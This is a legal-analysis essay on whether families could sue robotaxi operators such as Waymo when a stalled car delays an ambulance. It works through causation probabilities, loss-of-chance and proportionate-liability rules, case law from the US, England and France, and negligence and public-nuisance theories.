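A parked police car is a more serious problem for the family's case. Cruise said that a police vehicle in another lane also had to move before the ambulance could leave. If the ambulance could not have passed that vehicle, the robotaxi made no difference while both were in the way. Courts relax the but-for test where two wrongful acts would each have been enough to cause the harm, since otherwise each wrongdoer could escape liability by blaming the other. But a police car guarding a crash scene is not there wrongfully, so the operator would argue that the exception does not apply.

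Delays caused by crowds and traffic need similar treatment. If people in the street delayed the ambulance for two minutes before it reached the robotaxi, the operator should not be held responsible for those two minutes. But if traffic built up behind the stalled car and trapped the ambulance, the queue was a predictable result of the stop and would not break the chain of causation.

### What logs and medical records could prove

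The 11 per cent is only where a family with no other evidence would start. Three sets of records could change it.

The car's log would contain its position, whether it detected a siren, when it asked for remote help and when it got an answer. Journalists and city officials have depended on what operators chose to release, but a party to a lawsuit can demand such records, usually under an order that protects trade secrets. The family's lawyer would need to move quickly to ask the company to preserve them. If a company destroys evidence it should have kept, a court can penalise it or let the jury assume that the evidence was unfavourable.

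The dispatch record and the ambulance's location data would show when the crew set out, where they stopped and for how long. Other trips along the same route would show how long the drive normally takes. For the Natoma Street ambulance, these records could show how many of the 40 minutes of delay it spent behind the disabled Waymo. The clocks in the car, the ambulance and the dispatch centre may disagree. That could matter a great deal in a case like Davis's, where the disputed delay was at most a minute and a half.

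Medical records are the best evidence of causation. A defibrillator records the patient's heart rhythm and the time, a recording of the emergency call may show whether the patient was still breathing, and hospital scans or an autopsy show how bad the damage was. An autopsy that found a ruptured heart would take the probability close to zero. If the patient's heart was still beating when the car stopped, and the heart failed several minutes later while a crew with a defibrillator was stuck behind the car, the probability would be far higher than 11 per cent.

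Good records can show how long a delay lasted almost to the second, but a doctor still has to estimate what difference an earlier arrival would have made.

### Claims that could succeed

If P is the patient's chance of survival without the negligent delay and R is the chance with it, the probability that the delay caused a death is

(P − R) ÷ (1 − R)

This exceeds one half only if P is greater than (1 + R)/2. Since R cannot be negative, the family can win on these probabilities only if the patient had a better than even chance of survival to begin with, however long the block lasted.

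That rules out many of the cases that seem most outrageous. The table applies the formula to four patients. For cardiac arrest, it uses the loss of 7 per cent of the remaining chance of survival per minute. The figures for the allergic reaction are invented for illustration.

| Patient | Block | Chance of survival without it | Chance with it | Probability that the block caused the death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
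| Heart patient in the marathon figures | 4–5 minutes | 75% | 72% | 11% |
| Cardiac arrest, ordinary prospects | 40 minutes | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Cardiac arrest, unusually good prospects | 10 minutes | 70% | 34% | 55% |
| Severe allergic reaction | 20 minutes | 95% | 50% | 90% |

A 40-minute block removes almost all of an ordinary cardiac arrest patient's chance of survival, but the claim fails because nine in ten such patients would have died anyway. The third patient's family would probably win, but only if the patient had an exceptionally good chance of survival, for example because someone saw the collapse and started chest compressions at once, and the patient had a heart rhythm that a shock could correct. If the block lasted seven minutes, the same claim would narrowly fail.

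The strongest claims involve conditions that are fatal if untreated but that paramedics can nearly always treat, such as a severe allergic reaction or choking. Fire cases are more like these than like heart disease cases. In the Chicago railway case of 1908, jurors could infer without survival statistics that the waiting fire engines would have saved Thomas Houren's cottage.

### Paying for the lost chance

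The more-likely-than-not standard is especially hard on patients who are already very ill. If a doctor carelessly destroys a patient's 40 per cent chance of survival, the patient would probably have died anyway, so the standard is not met, however bad the mistake. Many American courts have responded with the doctrine of loss of chance, which awards damages for the lost chance instead of the death.

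The best-known early decision is the Washington Supreme Court's *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound* (1983). A delayed diagnosis of lung cancer had cut a man's chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 per cent. The court let the claim go ahead, although its judges disagreed on the reasons. An influential concurring opinion proposed awarding 14 per cent of full damages, the difference between the two figures.

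Massachusetts followed in 2008. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama told his doctor, Neil Birnbaum, that he had heartburn and difficulty breathing when he ate. Birnbaum diagnosed acid reflux without ordering tests and made similar diagnoses for years. A scan revealed a tumour in 1999, when the cancer was already incurable, and Matsuyama died that October. The jury found that his chance of survival was 37.5 per cent when Birnbaum was first negligent. It put the full loss at $875,000 and awarded 37.5 per cent of that, or $328,125.

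In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*, Chief Justice Marshall upheld the award by treating the lost chance of survival as the injury. She reasoned that this chance is valuable in itself, so a doctor who reduces it has already done harm. The family must still prove, on the ordinary standard, that the negligence reduced the chance, but need not prove that it caused the death. Marshall thought the old rule absurd because it gave full damages to the family of a patient with a 51 per cent chance and nothing to the family of one with 49.

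The court set out the calculation in five steps. The jury works out the full damages for the death, D, then the chance of survival before the negligence, P, and the chance after it, R. It subtracts R from P and multiplies the difference by D:

award = D × (P − R)

In the court's example, full damages for the death are $600,000 and the person's chance of survival falls from 45 to 15 per cent, so the award is 30 per cent of $600,000, or $180,000.

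The heart patients' chance of survival falls from 75 to 72 per cent, so each bereaved family would get 3 per cent of full damages. If all 28 families sued, they would together receive 84 per cent of the damages for one death, although the delay killed three people.

The formula produces this shortfall because the delay took three percentage points from all 100 patients, and only the 28 who died have families who sue. Simons argues that once a patient has died, the court should ignore the possibility of survival and award the probability that the negligence caused the death, which is 3 in 28. He calls this the ratio method, and the courts' formula the subtraction method. With full damages of $1 million for each death, the rules compare as follows:

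| Rule | Each of the 28 bereaved families | Each of the 72 survivors | Operator pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Subtraction, as in *Matsuyama* | $30,000 | Nothing | $840,000 |
| Subtraction, with everyone delayed able to claim | $30,000 | $30,000 | $3 million |
| Ratio | About $107,000 | Nothing | $3 million |

The three extra deaths represent a loss of $3 million, so the ratio method makes the operator pay for the loss it caused without compensating people who survived. When negligence removes the whole chance of survival, the ratio and subtraction methods give the same answer. Simons suspects that courts adopted subtraction from examples of that kind without noticing that the methods differ in other cases. In Matsuyama's case the difference was small, because the experts put his remaining chance at no more than 5 per cent. When the delay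 is a few minutes, most patients survive, so the difference is very large.

### Does the doctrine reach anyone but doctors?

Marshall expressly limited the Massachusetts decision to medical negligence, so it does not cover a robotaxi operator. She reasoned that reliable evidence about a person's chances is more likely to exist in medical cases, and that patients often arrive with less than an even chance, so the old rule repeatedly fails them. The patient is also the person least able to prevent the harm, which is equally true of someone in an ambulance behind a stalled car.

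Her other reason, the hardest for a family to overcome, is that doctors undertake to give their patients the best chance they can, while an operator makes no such promise to a stranger in an ambulance. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third*, which its members finished drafting in 2024, also deals with lost chance in a volume on medical malpractice.

Limiting the loss-of-chance doctrine to doctors is controversial. When the Washington Supreme Court extended the doctrine from death to disability in *Mohr v. Grantham* (2011), a dissenting judge objected that a lawyer's client still had to prove real harm while a doctor's patient did not. The judge would have removed this inequity by abandoning the doctrine, but extending the doctrine to other defendants would also work.

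There is some precedent for allowing recovery when there was a reasonable possibility of rescue. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a federal appeals court applied that standard to a sailor who disappeared from his ship and whose captain did not turn back to search. The defendant was a shipowner, not a doctor, but it had a duty to rescue its own crew, and a vehicle operator owes no such duty to a patient. *Delaney v. Cade* (1994), a Kansas case that Simons cites, is closer in its facts because a woman paralysed after a car crash could sue over a slow transfer to a better-equipped hospital, but the defendant was a doctor.

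The patient's original chances may also limit the doctrine. Courts usually describe it as a remedy for people who had less than an even chance of survival, whereas the heart patient had a 75 per cent chance. Simons thinks this should not matter, because the patient's family has the same problem of proof. The Massachusetts model jury instruction, *Loss of Chance*, seems consistent with this view. It has jurors consider the lost chance only if they decide that the negligence did not cause the death, and it includes a chance below 50 per cent as one possible case but does not require it.

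### California and Texas

Courts in the two states with the best-known American incidents refuse to compensate lost chances even when the defendant is a doctor, so the question of whether the doctrine covers other defendants hardly arises there.

A California jury awarded Kenneth Dumas $321,400 for a late diagnosis of lung cancer after the trial judge told jurors they could compensate him for a lost chance. In *Dumas v. Cooney*, Justice Premo (1991) rejected that instruction and required a reasonable medical probability that the negligence had caused the harm. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), the California Court of Appeal rejected a claimant's argument that state law allowed a wrongful death claim even when the patient's chance of survival had been below 50 per cent. In *Give Me a Fighting Chance*, Schersei (2022) was still urging California to adopt the lost-chance doctrine.

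The Texas Supreme Court rejected the loss-of-chance doctrine in *Kramer v. Lewisville Memorial Hospital* (1993). Chief Justice Phillips held that neither the wrongful death statute nor the common law should allow recovery where the bad outcome would probably have happened anyway. In dissent, Justice Hightower called the 50 per cent threshold arbitrary and pointed out that at least sixteen states had abandoned it.

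Texas confirmed its position on 10 April 2026 in *In re Leo Lapuerta, M.D., F.A.C.S*, less than six weeks after a Waymo got in the way of an ambulance in Austin. A bandsaw had nearly severed a man's finger, and he blamed his surgeon for its eventual loss. His own expert put the chance of saving a working finger at 10 per cent or less. The court restored an 11–1 verdict for the surgeon and held that the rule applied to injuries as well as deaths.

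The rule also applies to delayed treatment. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the defendants argued that a stroke patient, Randall Young, would have had less than a 51 per cent chance of benefiting from a clot-dissolving drug even if he had received it in time. An operator could make the same argument about most patients in ambulances. The 74-year-old heart patient had a 75 per cent chance of survival and so would pass this test, but her family would still lose because the delay reduced that chance so little.

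### England and France

English courts have also refused to award damages for a lost chance of recovery. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a 13-year-old boy injured his hip in a fall, and a hospital missed the injury for five days. The trial judge found a 75 per cent chance that the boy would have been permanently disabled even with prompt treatment, and awarded him a quarter of the damages. The House of Lords, then the highest court, overturned the award. It reasoned that when he reached hospital the joint either could still be saved or could not, and that it probably could not.

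This reasoning fits an ambulance delay poorly. When the ambulance sets out, a heart attack patient's survival is often still undecided, because it depends partly on how soon treatment starts. But the Lords went further in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a doctor had wrongly told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. The resulting delay in treating his cancer cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42 to 25 per cent. By three votes to two, the Lords refused to compensate him. Gregg was still alive, and Simons attributes the decision partly to how estimates of his prospects had changed over time.

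French courts have long compensated the loss of a chance, in claims against doctors and others. For example, a client whose lawyer misses a deadline can claim for the lost chance of winning the case. The claimant must show that a real chance has certainly been lost, and the court awards a fraction of the full loss that reflects how good the chance was. A French family could therefore bring such a claim against a robotaxi operator, but it would have to persuade the court that a delay of a few minutes had deprived the patient of a real chance of survival.

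### Should courts relax the standard?

One argument for relaxing the standard is that plaintiffs would rarely meet it. Obstructions usually last minutes and patients in ambulances are often very ill, so in nearly every case the delay will probably not have caused the death. An operator could contribute to a death each year and never lose a lawsuit over one. The Herskovits court objected to giving careless doctors a "blanket release from liability," and the same objection applies to these operators.

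The operator also helped to create the uncertainty, because its car prevented the prompt treatment whose effect is now in question. In *Hicks v. United States* (1966), a federal court thought it unfair to demand certainty from a patient about events that the wrongdoer had prevented. This is a good reason not to demand certainty, but it doesn't show that 11 per cent should be enough, because most of the doubt comes from the patient's heart disease, which the operator did not cause.

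The main objection is that relaxing the rule in a single case would usually give money to the wrong family. The delay had nothing to do with 25 of the 28 deaths, yet under the subtraction method each of those 25 families would receive $30,000. The three families the operator did harm would get 3 per cent of their loss. A court that keeps to the ordinary standard also fails those three families, but it decides the other 25 cases correctly.

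Treating the lost chance itself as the injury also makes it hard to say where liability should stop. The 72 heart patients who survived lost the same three points. Simons points out that everyone a speeding driver endangers could then claim, even if the car hit nobody. He would avoid this by treating lost-chance awards as an exception to the rules on causation, available only to people who have suffered the eventual harm.

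Operators might in turn demand a discount whenever the probability is between 50 and 100 per cent. The allergic patient's family would then get 90 per cent of its damages instead of all of them. This would be consistent, and Simons thinks it arguably preferable, but he reports that no court has officially adopted it. Baroness Hale, one of the majority in *Gregg v Scott*, worried that lost-chance claims would lead courts to apply such discounts and unsettle ordinary injury cases.

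Weak evidence is a more serious objection than any of these. Simons supports partial awards only where the same problem of proof keeps recurring and reliable statistics exist. Ambulance delays are a recurring problem, but reliable statistics don't yet exist outside cardiac arrest. Marshall distinguished the size of a probability from the confidence with which experts can estimate it, and a small chance can be well established, as it often is for a cancer of known stage. But the marathon study's confidence interval is so wide that an award on a $1 million claim could reasonably be anything from $7,000 to $60,000. Better research on delays could largely answer this objection.

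Even then, few families would be likely to sue. A lost-chance claim needs medical experts to estimate the patient's prospects, and a claim against an operator would also need experts to interpret the car's logs. Most lawyers would probably turn down a case with an expected award of $30,000.

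## What if the deaths are real but no victim can be identified?

Suppose a robotaxi company carelessly holds up the ambulances of 100 heart patients. On the marathon figures, 28 of them die, including three who would have lived without the delay, but nobody can tell which three. Each family can show only a 3 in 28 chance that the delay killed its relative, so in California or Texas all 28 would lose and the company would pay nothing. It would also pay nothing if it delayed another hundred patients the following year.

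### Errors that do not cancel out

The more-likely-than-not standard leads to mistakes in both directions, and sometimes they balance. Imagine that a company's carelessness is 60 per cent likely to have caused each of 100 deaths and 40 per cent likely to have caused each of 100 others. It caused about 100 of the 200 deaths. Courts would make the company pay in full for every death in the first group and nothing for those in the second, so it would pay for 100. Some of the money would go to the wrong families, but the company would have the right incentive to be careful.

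Pressman (2026) explains in *Probabilistic Tort Law* that this balance requires a party's cases to fall evenly on both sides of 50 per cent. If nearly all of them fall below it, the errors all favour the same party. *Probabilistic Recoveries, Restitution, and Recurring Wrongs* (Levmore, 1990) is the classic discussion of such wrongs. Simons quotes the law professor Ariel Porat's example of a hospital unit whose very ill patients have, on average, a 30 per cent chance of recovery. Its doctors are sometimes negligent, but most of the patients would probably have died anyway, so the hospital hardly ever pays.

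Simons contrasts such doctors with a boat owner who fails to carry lifesaving equipment. Some people who fall overboard drown at once, but others stay afloat long enough for a lifebelt to save them. The owner cannot know in advance which will happen, so the threat of paying in full for a preventable drowning is a good reason to buy the equipment.

A robotaxi operator is partly in the boat owner's position, because it might next delay an ambulance going to a patient with a severe allergic reaction, whose family would probably win. But such wins would be too rare to balance the errors, which would mostly favour the operator. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the delay killed the allergic patient, paying in full overcharges the operator by a tenth of a death. It would take 30 such successful claims to make up for the three unpaid deaths among 100 delayed heart patients, and heart trouble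 is a far more common emergency than a fatal allergic reaction.

Courts may be less strict in practice. Stremitzer and Tabbach discuss a careless act that raises a risk from 40 to 50 per cent. The chance that the act caused the harm is 20 per cent, so in theory the careless person owes nothing, but Stremitzer and Tabbach doubt that courts decide cases this way. Jurors who dislike robotaxis may find for a family on weak evidence, and an operator may settle to avoid publicity.

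### Market-share liability

Courts have made several exceptions to the ordinary rule when the cause of a harm is uncertain. The best-known American exception is market-share liability, from the California Supreme Court's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The plaintiffs were women with tumours whose mothers had taken DES, a synthetic oestrogen, during pregnancy. According to *All-or-Nothing, or Something* (Pelled, 2021), they could prove that DES had caused the tumours but not which company had made the pills. The court made each company pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it could show that it had not made the pills.

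Every woman who won such a case was a victim of DES. A company with a tenth of the market would pay about a tenth of the damages overall, roughly the harm its own pills did. The only doubt was which company owed money to which woman.

With robotaxis, the company is easy to identify and its logs show where the car stood, but nobody knows whether the car harmed a particular patient. The other possible cause is a heart attack, so there is no other company to pay part of the damages based on its market share.

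Market-share liability could help in the unusual case where a crew remembers a stalled robotaxi but not which company operated it. *Beyond Market Share Liability* suggests using other data to divide liability when products are not equally dangerous. A court could similarly use each operator's record of stops in the area instead of its number of cars. But the family would still have to show that the stop caused the death.

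### Material increase in risk

James McGhee got dermatitis from dust in the brick kilns he emptied. His employer was not at fault for the dust but was at fault for providing no showers, so McGhee cycled home with the dust still on his skin. Doctors could not say whether a shower would have prevented the disease. In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), the House of Lords still held the employer liable because the lack of showers had materially increased his risk of dermatitis.

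*McGhee* is much closer than *Sindell* to the case of a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, because it involved one careless party and one other possible cause that was nobody's fault. A lawyer could argue that the robotaxi prolonged the time a heart attack went untreated, just as the lack of showers prolonged McGhee's contact with the dust.

The Lords later applied the same idea to mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), more than one employer had exposed the same worker to asbestos, and nobody could tell whose fibres had started the tumour. The Lords held each employer liable for the whole loss. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), they limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, but Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma within three months.

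Enid Costello's case is the most useful comparison for the ambulance figures. She worked in the offices of a steel drum factory, where breathing in small amounts of asbestos raised her risk of mesothelioma by 18 per cent over the risk from the general air. That implies about a 15 per cent chance that the factory caused her death. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court refused to require proof that the factory had doubled her risk, and her family recovered full damages. An ambulance delay raises the heart patients' risk of death by 12 per cent, but an English court would probably award their families nothing.

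The difference comes from limits on the exception. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), doctors had carelessly given a premature baby too much oxygen, but several other conditions could also have damaged his sight, and the Lords applied the ordinary rule. *Fairchild* confined the exception, roughly, to possible causes that work in the same way. In the later case of *Gregg v Scott*, the closest English case to a delayed ambulance, the Lords declined to extend the exception to a patient whose cancer treatment had come too late, and his claim failed.

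There is some reason for the limit. Under the ordinary rule, a worker whom several employers had wrongly exposed to asbestos could recover from none of them, although one of them had certainly caused the disease. Most of the 28 heart patients, by contrast, would have died however quickly the ambulance came. But Costello would probably have died anyway too, so it is hard to defend giving her family a full award and the ambulance patients' families nothing.

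### When several parties cause the delay

An operator's vehicle is often not the only thing delaying an ambulance. Pressman cites a section of the Restatement (Second) of Torts that covers cases where several parties acted wrongfully but only one caused the harm. If nobody can tell which one, each must prove that it did not cause the harm. This rule does not fit a delayed ambulance, because the delays add up and no single delay is the sole cause.

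The arithmetic of shared delays is awkward. Take 1,000 people in cardiac arrest, 10 per cent of whom would survive with a prompt ambulance and whose chance then falls by 7 per cent a minute. A carelessly parked lorry holds up their ambulances for ten minutes, and a robotaxi for another five:

| Delay | Survivors |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Robotaxi only, 5 minutes | 70 |
| Lorry only, 10 minutes | 48 |
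| Both, 15 minutes | 34 |

Together the two vehicles caused 66 deaths. Removing only the robotaxi would have saved 14 people, and removing only the lorry would have saved 36, so the but-for test holds the owners responsible for only 50 deaths and leaves 16 assigned to neither. A court could avoid this by dividing all 66 deaths in proportion to the minutes of delay each vehicle added, which gives 22 to the robotaxi and 44 to the lorry. That seems fairer, and it is also fair for the San Francisco blackout, when jammed streets and stalled cars slowed the same ambulances.

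But courts normally divide damages only after a family has proved that the defendants together caused the death. Here the two delays account for 66 of 966 deaths, or about 7 per cent, so the claim would fail before the court considered each defendant's share.

*Proportional Liability* (Fischer, 1993) describes a related difficulty that Fischer calls the probability paradox. Someone carelessly leaves a land mine in a road, where it has an 80 per cent chance of killing a driver. If nine other people leave identical mines, the chance that any one mine kills the driver is only a tenth. Each person then has much less financial reason to remove their mine, although each has been just as careless. By the same logic, an operator would owe less for blocking an ambulance in a city where ambulances were already slow, since fewer cardiac arrest patients there would have survived even without the blockage.

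### Paying in proportion to the probability

Under proportionate liability, a defendant pays a share of the damage equal to the probability that it caused the damage. This extends the ratio method for lost chances to any defendant, including a robotaxi operator. If full damages were $1 million per death, each of the 28 families would receive 3/28 of that, or about $107,000, and the operator would pay $3 million in total, the full damages for three deaths.

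Rosenberg (1984), in *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases*, argued for proportionate liability in lawsuits over DES and asbestos, where causation is often impossible to prove under the ordinary standard. Shavell (1985), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, used a theoretical model to compare the incentives that different liability rules create. Under a fixed threshold such as 50 per cent, companies can have too little reason to reduce risks if the probability that they caused the harm is always below the threshold, and too much if it is always above. Proportionate liability avoids both problems because a company's expected payments match the harm it expects to cause.

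Pressman would apply the rule to every kind of tort. In one of his examples, a contraceptive device raised a woman's risk of pelvic inflammatory disease from 3 per cent to somewhere between 3.9 and 5.7 per cent. She developed the disease and recovered no damages, because even the higher figure gives only a 47 per cent probability that the device caused it. Under his rule she would receive between 23 and 47 per cent of her damages. A man whose swine flu vaccine had multiplied his risk of a nerve disease by about 3.4 recovered full damages, but would receive about 71 per cent under Pressman's rule.

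Pressman insists on discounting the strong claims as well as paying the weak ones. If the strong claims were paid in full, a company would pay for the right number of deaths among heart patients but too many among allergic patients. Under the discount, families with strong claims would receive less.

Pelled thinks the best rule depends on who knows the facts. Proportionate liability gives better incentives when neither the parties nor the court know them, but when only one party does, it tends to weaken that party's reason to obey the law. In an ambulance case, nobody knows whether the heart patient would have lived, so on Pelled's reasoning a proportionate award suits that question. But the operator has logs showing how long its car stood there and when it asked for help. The ordinary standard of proof seems better for deciding those facts, since reducing damages for doubt would reward an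 operator whose records were unclear.

In *Tort Liability under Uncertainty* (2001), Porat and Alex Stein offer another basis for partial awards. They treat the loss of evidence as a harm in its own right, so a defendant whose wrong makes it impossible to prove what happened should pay for that loss. A blocked ambulance deprives the family of some evidence, such as an early recording of the patient's heart rhythm. But even perfect records would leave most of the doubt in the heart patient's case, because a doctor would still have to guess what earlier treatment could have achieved.

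### Paying for the risk instead

The operator could also pay each of the 100 delayed patients $30,000 for the added risk, whether or not they died, which again comes to $3 million. Fischer distinguishes paying people for risk before any injury from paying them after it. He also describes a compromise in which the company puts money into a fund or buys insurance that later pays those who fall ill.

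These ideas come mainly from disputes over toxic substances, where an illness may appear decades after the exposure, when the company may no longer exist. There is much less reason to pay early in ambulance cases, because most patients who die do so within weeks. Simons objects, convincingly in this case, that paying survivors takes money from the people who suffered the harm and gives it to people who certainly did not.

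A practical weakness of paying only bereaved families is that many will not sue. If only seven of the 28 families claimed, the operator would pay $750,000 for three deaths. Letting survivors claim would hardly solve this, since people who have recovered are even less likely to go to court.

### Does the money reach the right people?

The main moral objection comes from corrective justice, the principle that whoever wrongfully causes a loss should repair it for the person who suffered it. As Pelled sets out the argument, the operator either wrongfully caused a family's loss and owes all of it, or did not and owes nothing. An award of 3/28 fits neither case.

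Critics often object that proportionate liability abandons the requirement of causation. Pelled replies that the ordinary rule also awards damages without certainty, since a family whose case is 55 per cent likely to be true receives full damages despite a 45 per cent chance that the defendant did no harm. Pelled still concludes that corrective justice favours the ordinary rule, because that rule treats the two sides equally and settles on a version of events that could be true.

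The running example shows how far each rule is from perfect compensation, in which the three wronged families would get $1 million each and everyone else nothing:

| Rule | Operator pays | Shortfall for the 3 wronged families | Paid to people the delay did not harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Nothing | $3 million | Nothing |
| Proportionate, 28 families | $3 million | $2.68 million | $2.68 million |
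| Added risk, all 100 patients | $3 million | $2.91 million | $2.91 million |

Proportionate liability leaves the three families little better off. It gives them 11 per cent of what they should have and sends the other 89 per cent to families the operator did not harm. Simons accepts that partial awards get every individual case wrong, but thinks the number of errors is not the most important thing for policy. He is right if the aim is to make careless companies pay for the harm they do, but the scheme compensates people poorly whenever the attributable share is low.

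The arguments for market-share liability do not easily apply to the heart patients' case. Pressman reports that Arthur Ripstein and Benjamin Zipursky consider market-share liability consistent with corrective justice. Under *Sindell*, money at least goes to people whom some company wronged. Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, argues that refusing liability merely because the evidence is statistical can be a serious injustice to a victim who faces a group of possible wrongdoers. The heart patients' families face one possible wrongdoer and do not know whether they are victims. Three of them suffer the injustice Ross describes, but if a court paid all 28 to avoid it, most of the money would go to families who are not victims.

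### Is it worth the cost?

Under a rule that pays 11 per cent of the damages, each family would still have to prove carelessness, the length of the delay and the patient's prospects, which is most of the work of a full trial. Rosenberg considered the cost of suing case by case the second great obstacle to such claims, after the standard of proof. In *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases* (1996) he argued for deciding claims about risk collectively, mainly because of deterrence. One proceeding could settle how much a five-minute delay adds to the risk for heart patients, and every later case could use the result.

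There may be too few robotaxi claims to make this worthwhile. The middle estimate for Waymo's whole fleet was 0.35 deaths a year. At $1 million each, proportionate damages would be at most $350,000 a year, or about $120 a car, which might pay for a few extra remote agents. If that estimate is right, the payment should be small because the expected harm is small. On the high estimate of 26 deaths, damages would be $26 million a year, enough to change how an operator staffs its service.

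Weak data is as much a problem here as it is for lost-chance awards. Pressman would let judges decide case by case whether the evidence is too speculative, instead of excluding everyone but doctors. This is workable because judges already assess expert evidence, but at present most ambulance claims outside cardiac arrest would probably fail the test.

Another difficulty is deciding how far this liability should extend. Gifford (2006) points out that workers' compensation pays injured employees without the usual proof of individual causation, but statutes limit who can claim and who must pay. Courts that dropped the requirement in ordinary lawsuits did so without those limits. If an operator must pay for a 3 in 28 chance, so must a careless van driver, and perhaps a city that employs too few crews. Legislators could limit the rule to robotaxi fleets, but a judge would struggle to explain why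 the principle applied only to them.

Courts could instead take away what the operator saved by being careless, which avoids asking who died. But Levmore and Stuntz describe a problem with this approach in *Remedies and Incentives in Private and Public Law*. A company that saves $50 by skipping a precaution, and repays it only when a victim appears, still profits from the years without one. If victims appear three times in four, the court must multiply the $50 by 1.33 to remove the profit. When no victim can ever prove a case, as with the 28 families, no multiplier is large enough. Courts would have to order repayment for the obstruction itself, which makes the order much like a fine.

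### Can a city sue for everyone?

A city could also sue on behalf of the public. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, and blocking a highway is one of the oldest examples. California's Civil Code defines nuisance to include unlawfully obstructing a public street, and a city attorney can ask a court to stop a public nuisance. The city would have to prove that the interference was substantial and unreasonable, but not that anybody died, so it would not need to identify the three patients the delays killed.

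California has used public nuisance law where individual causation could not be proved. In 2017, in a case that ten cities and counties joined, the Court of Appeal upheld the liability of three companies that had promoted lead paint, without requiring proof of whose paint was in which house. The companies had to pay into a fund for removing paint from older homes. Other states are less willing to do this. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company did not control the drugs once it had sold them. That reasoning would not protect a robotaxi operator, which still controls its cars when they are stopped in the road.

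Another obstacle is that operators run under state permits, and California law protects conduct that a statute expressly authorises, though a permit to carry passengers would be hard to read as permission to block ambulances. The state's courts also cannot interfere with the Public Utilities Commission's decisions, and an order to shrink a fleet might count as interference. In Texas, where the state forbids cities to regulate autonomous vehicles, an operator would argue that a city's lawsuit was an attempt to do so.

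A public nuisance case mainly affects an operator's future conduct. A court could order the operator to answer its emergency hotline within a minute, or to take cars off the road early in a power cut. The family of a patient who died would normally get nothing. Private people can sue over a public nuisance only if they suffered a different kind of harm from the rest of the public, and a family that met this condition would still have to prove causation.

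Cities could also try to recover their own costs, but American courts usually refuse. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), a federal appeals court would not let the city charge a railway for an evacuation after tank cars derailed. It held that taxpayers normally bear the cost of emergency services, and that any change was up to legislators. Even a successful claim would be small. At $200 an hour, the time San Francisco's dispatchers spent on the phone with Waymo during the blackout would come to about $500.

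## Who is liable under present law?

Courts will seldom find that a blocked ambulance caused a particular death, but suppose that one did. The Austin shooting of 1 March 2026 is a realistic setting, because more went wrong that night than the well-known video shows. According to the Austin Chronicle, the Waymo in the video blocked Nueces Street about eight minutes after the first emergency call. Minutes later, firefighters reported four or five Waymos standing at Sixth and Guadalupe Streets, with ambulances backing up behind them. Police and firefighters waved the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff.

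As the Chronicle reports it, the city's assurance that patients' care did not suffer covers only the blockage on Nueces Street. A hypothetical case helps compare the laws under which a family might sue. In this case, one of the wounded dies waiting for an ambulance in that queue, and a surgeon convinces a court that help five minutes earlier would have saved them. There is no evidence that anyone died in this way.

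### Was the operator careless?

In most American states the family would start with negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. It could base its claim on decisions by Waymo's managers, such as how many remote agents to employ and how quickly to keep cars away from an emergency, rather than on the software. Austin expects operators to draw an electronic boundary of about 1,000 feet around a major emergency scene. Roger Patterson, a commander in the ambulance service, told council members that the boundary that night was "significantly smaller".

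To show that Waymo could have foreseen the danger, the family could cite a police lieutenant who told the same hearing that officers had noticed since July 2023 that autonomous vehicles struggled to follow human traffic directions. The family might also cite the school bus violations reported in The Texas Tribune's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026). The school district had given Waymo 25 tickets for passing stopped buses, and the violations continued after the company updated its software. A judge might exclude the bus evidence because it concerns a different fault.

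Waymo told FOX 7 Austin (*Austin 6th Street shooting*) that the first car, on Nueces Street, had come to a blocked road, had begun a U-turn and had "briefly yielded" when an ambulance appeared. That may persuade a jury that the car behaved reasonably, but it does not explain why the cars at Guadalupe Street stayed where they were while officers told them to go.

If a remote agent had given a car a wrong answer, the company would normally have to pay for its employee's mistake, though perhaps not for a contractor's. Riders in Austin call a Waymo through the Uber app, as Axios reports, so the family might sue Uber too. That claim looks weak because Uber does not control how the cars drive.

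American judges sometimes express reasonable care as a formula, which comes from a 1947 case about a barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. On the middle estimate, obstructions by Waymo's whole fleet contribute to 0.35 deaths a year. If a life is worth $13 million, close to the value that the US Department of Transportation uses, the expected loss is about $4.5 million a year. Keeping ten more remote agents on duty round the clock would take about 42 full-time staff, who would cost about $2.5 million a year at $60,000 each. They would be worth hiring only if they prevented more than half of the deaths, which is doubtful because on most days the cars presumably get quick answers already. On the high estimate of 26 deaths a year, it would be careless not to hire them.

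Waymo would find it much harder to excuse not taking cheaper precautions, such as keeping agents on call for power cuts, suspending the service as soon as waiting times pass a set limit, or drawing a bigger boundary sooner. The family's lawyer would do better to focus on these than on the ordinary size of the workforce.

### Who counts as the driver?

Traffic law could make the family's case simpler. When an ambulance approaches with its siren and lights on, a Texas driver must give way, pull over as close as possible to the right edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and stop until it has passed. In many states, a driver who breaks a safety rule like this without a good excuse is automatically negligent, which lawyers call negligence per se. A robotaxi that stops in the middle of the road when it detects a siren has done only part of what the rule requires. But a car boxed in by traffic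 has a good excuse, and a genuine breakdown may also be one.

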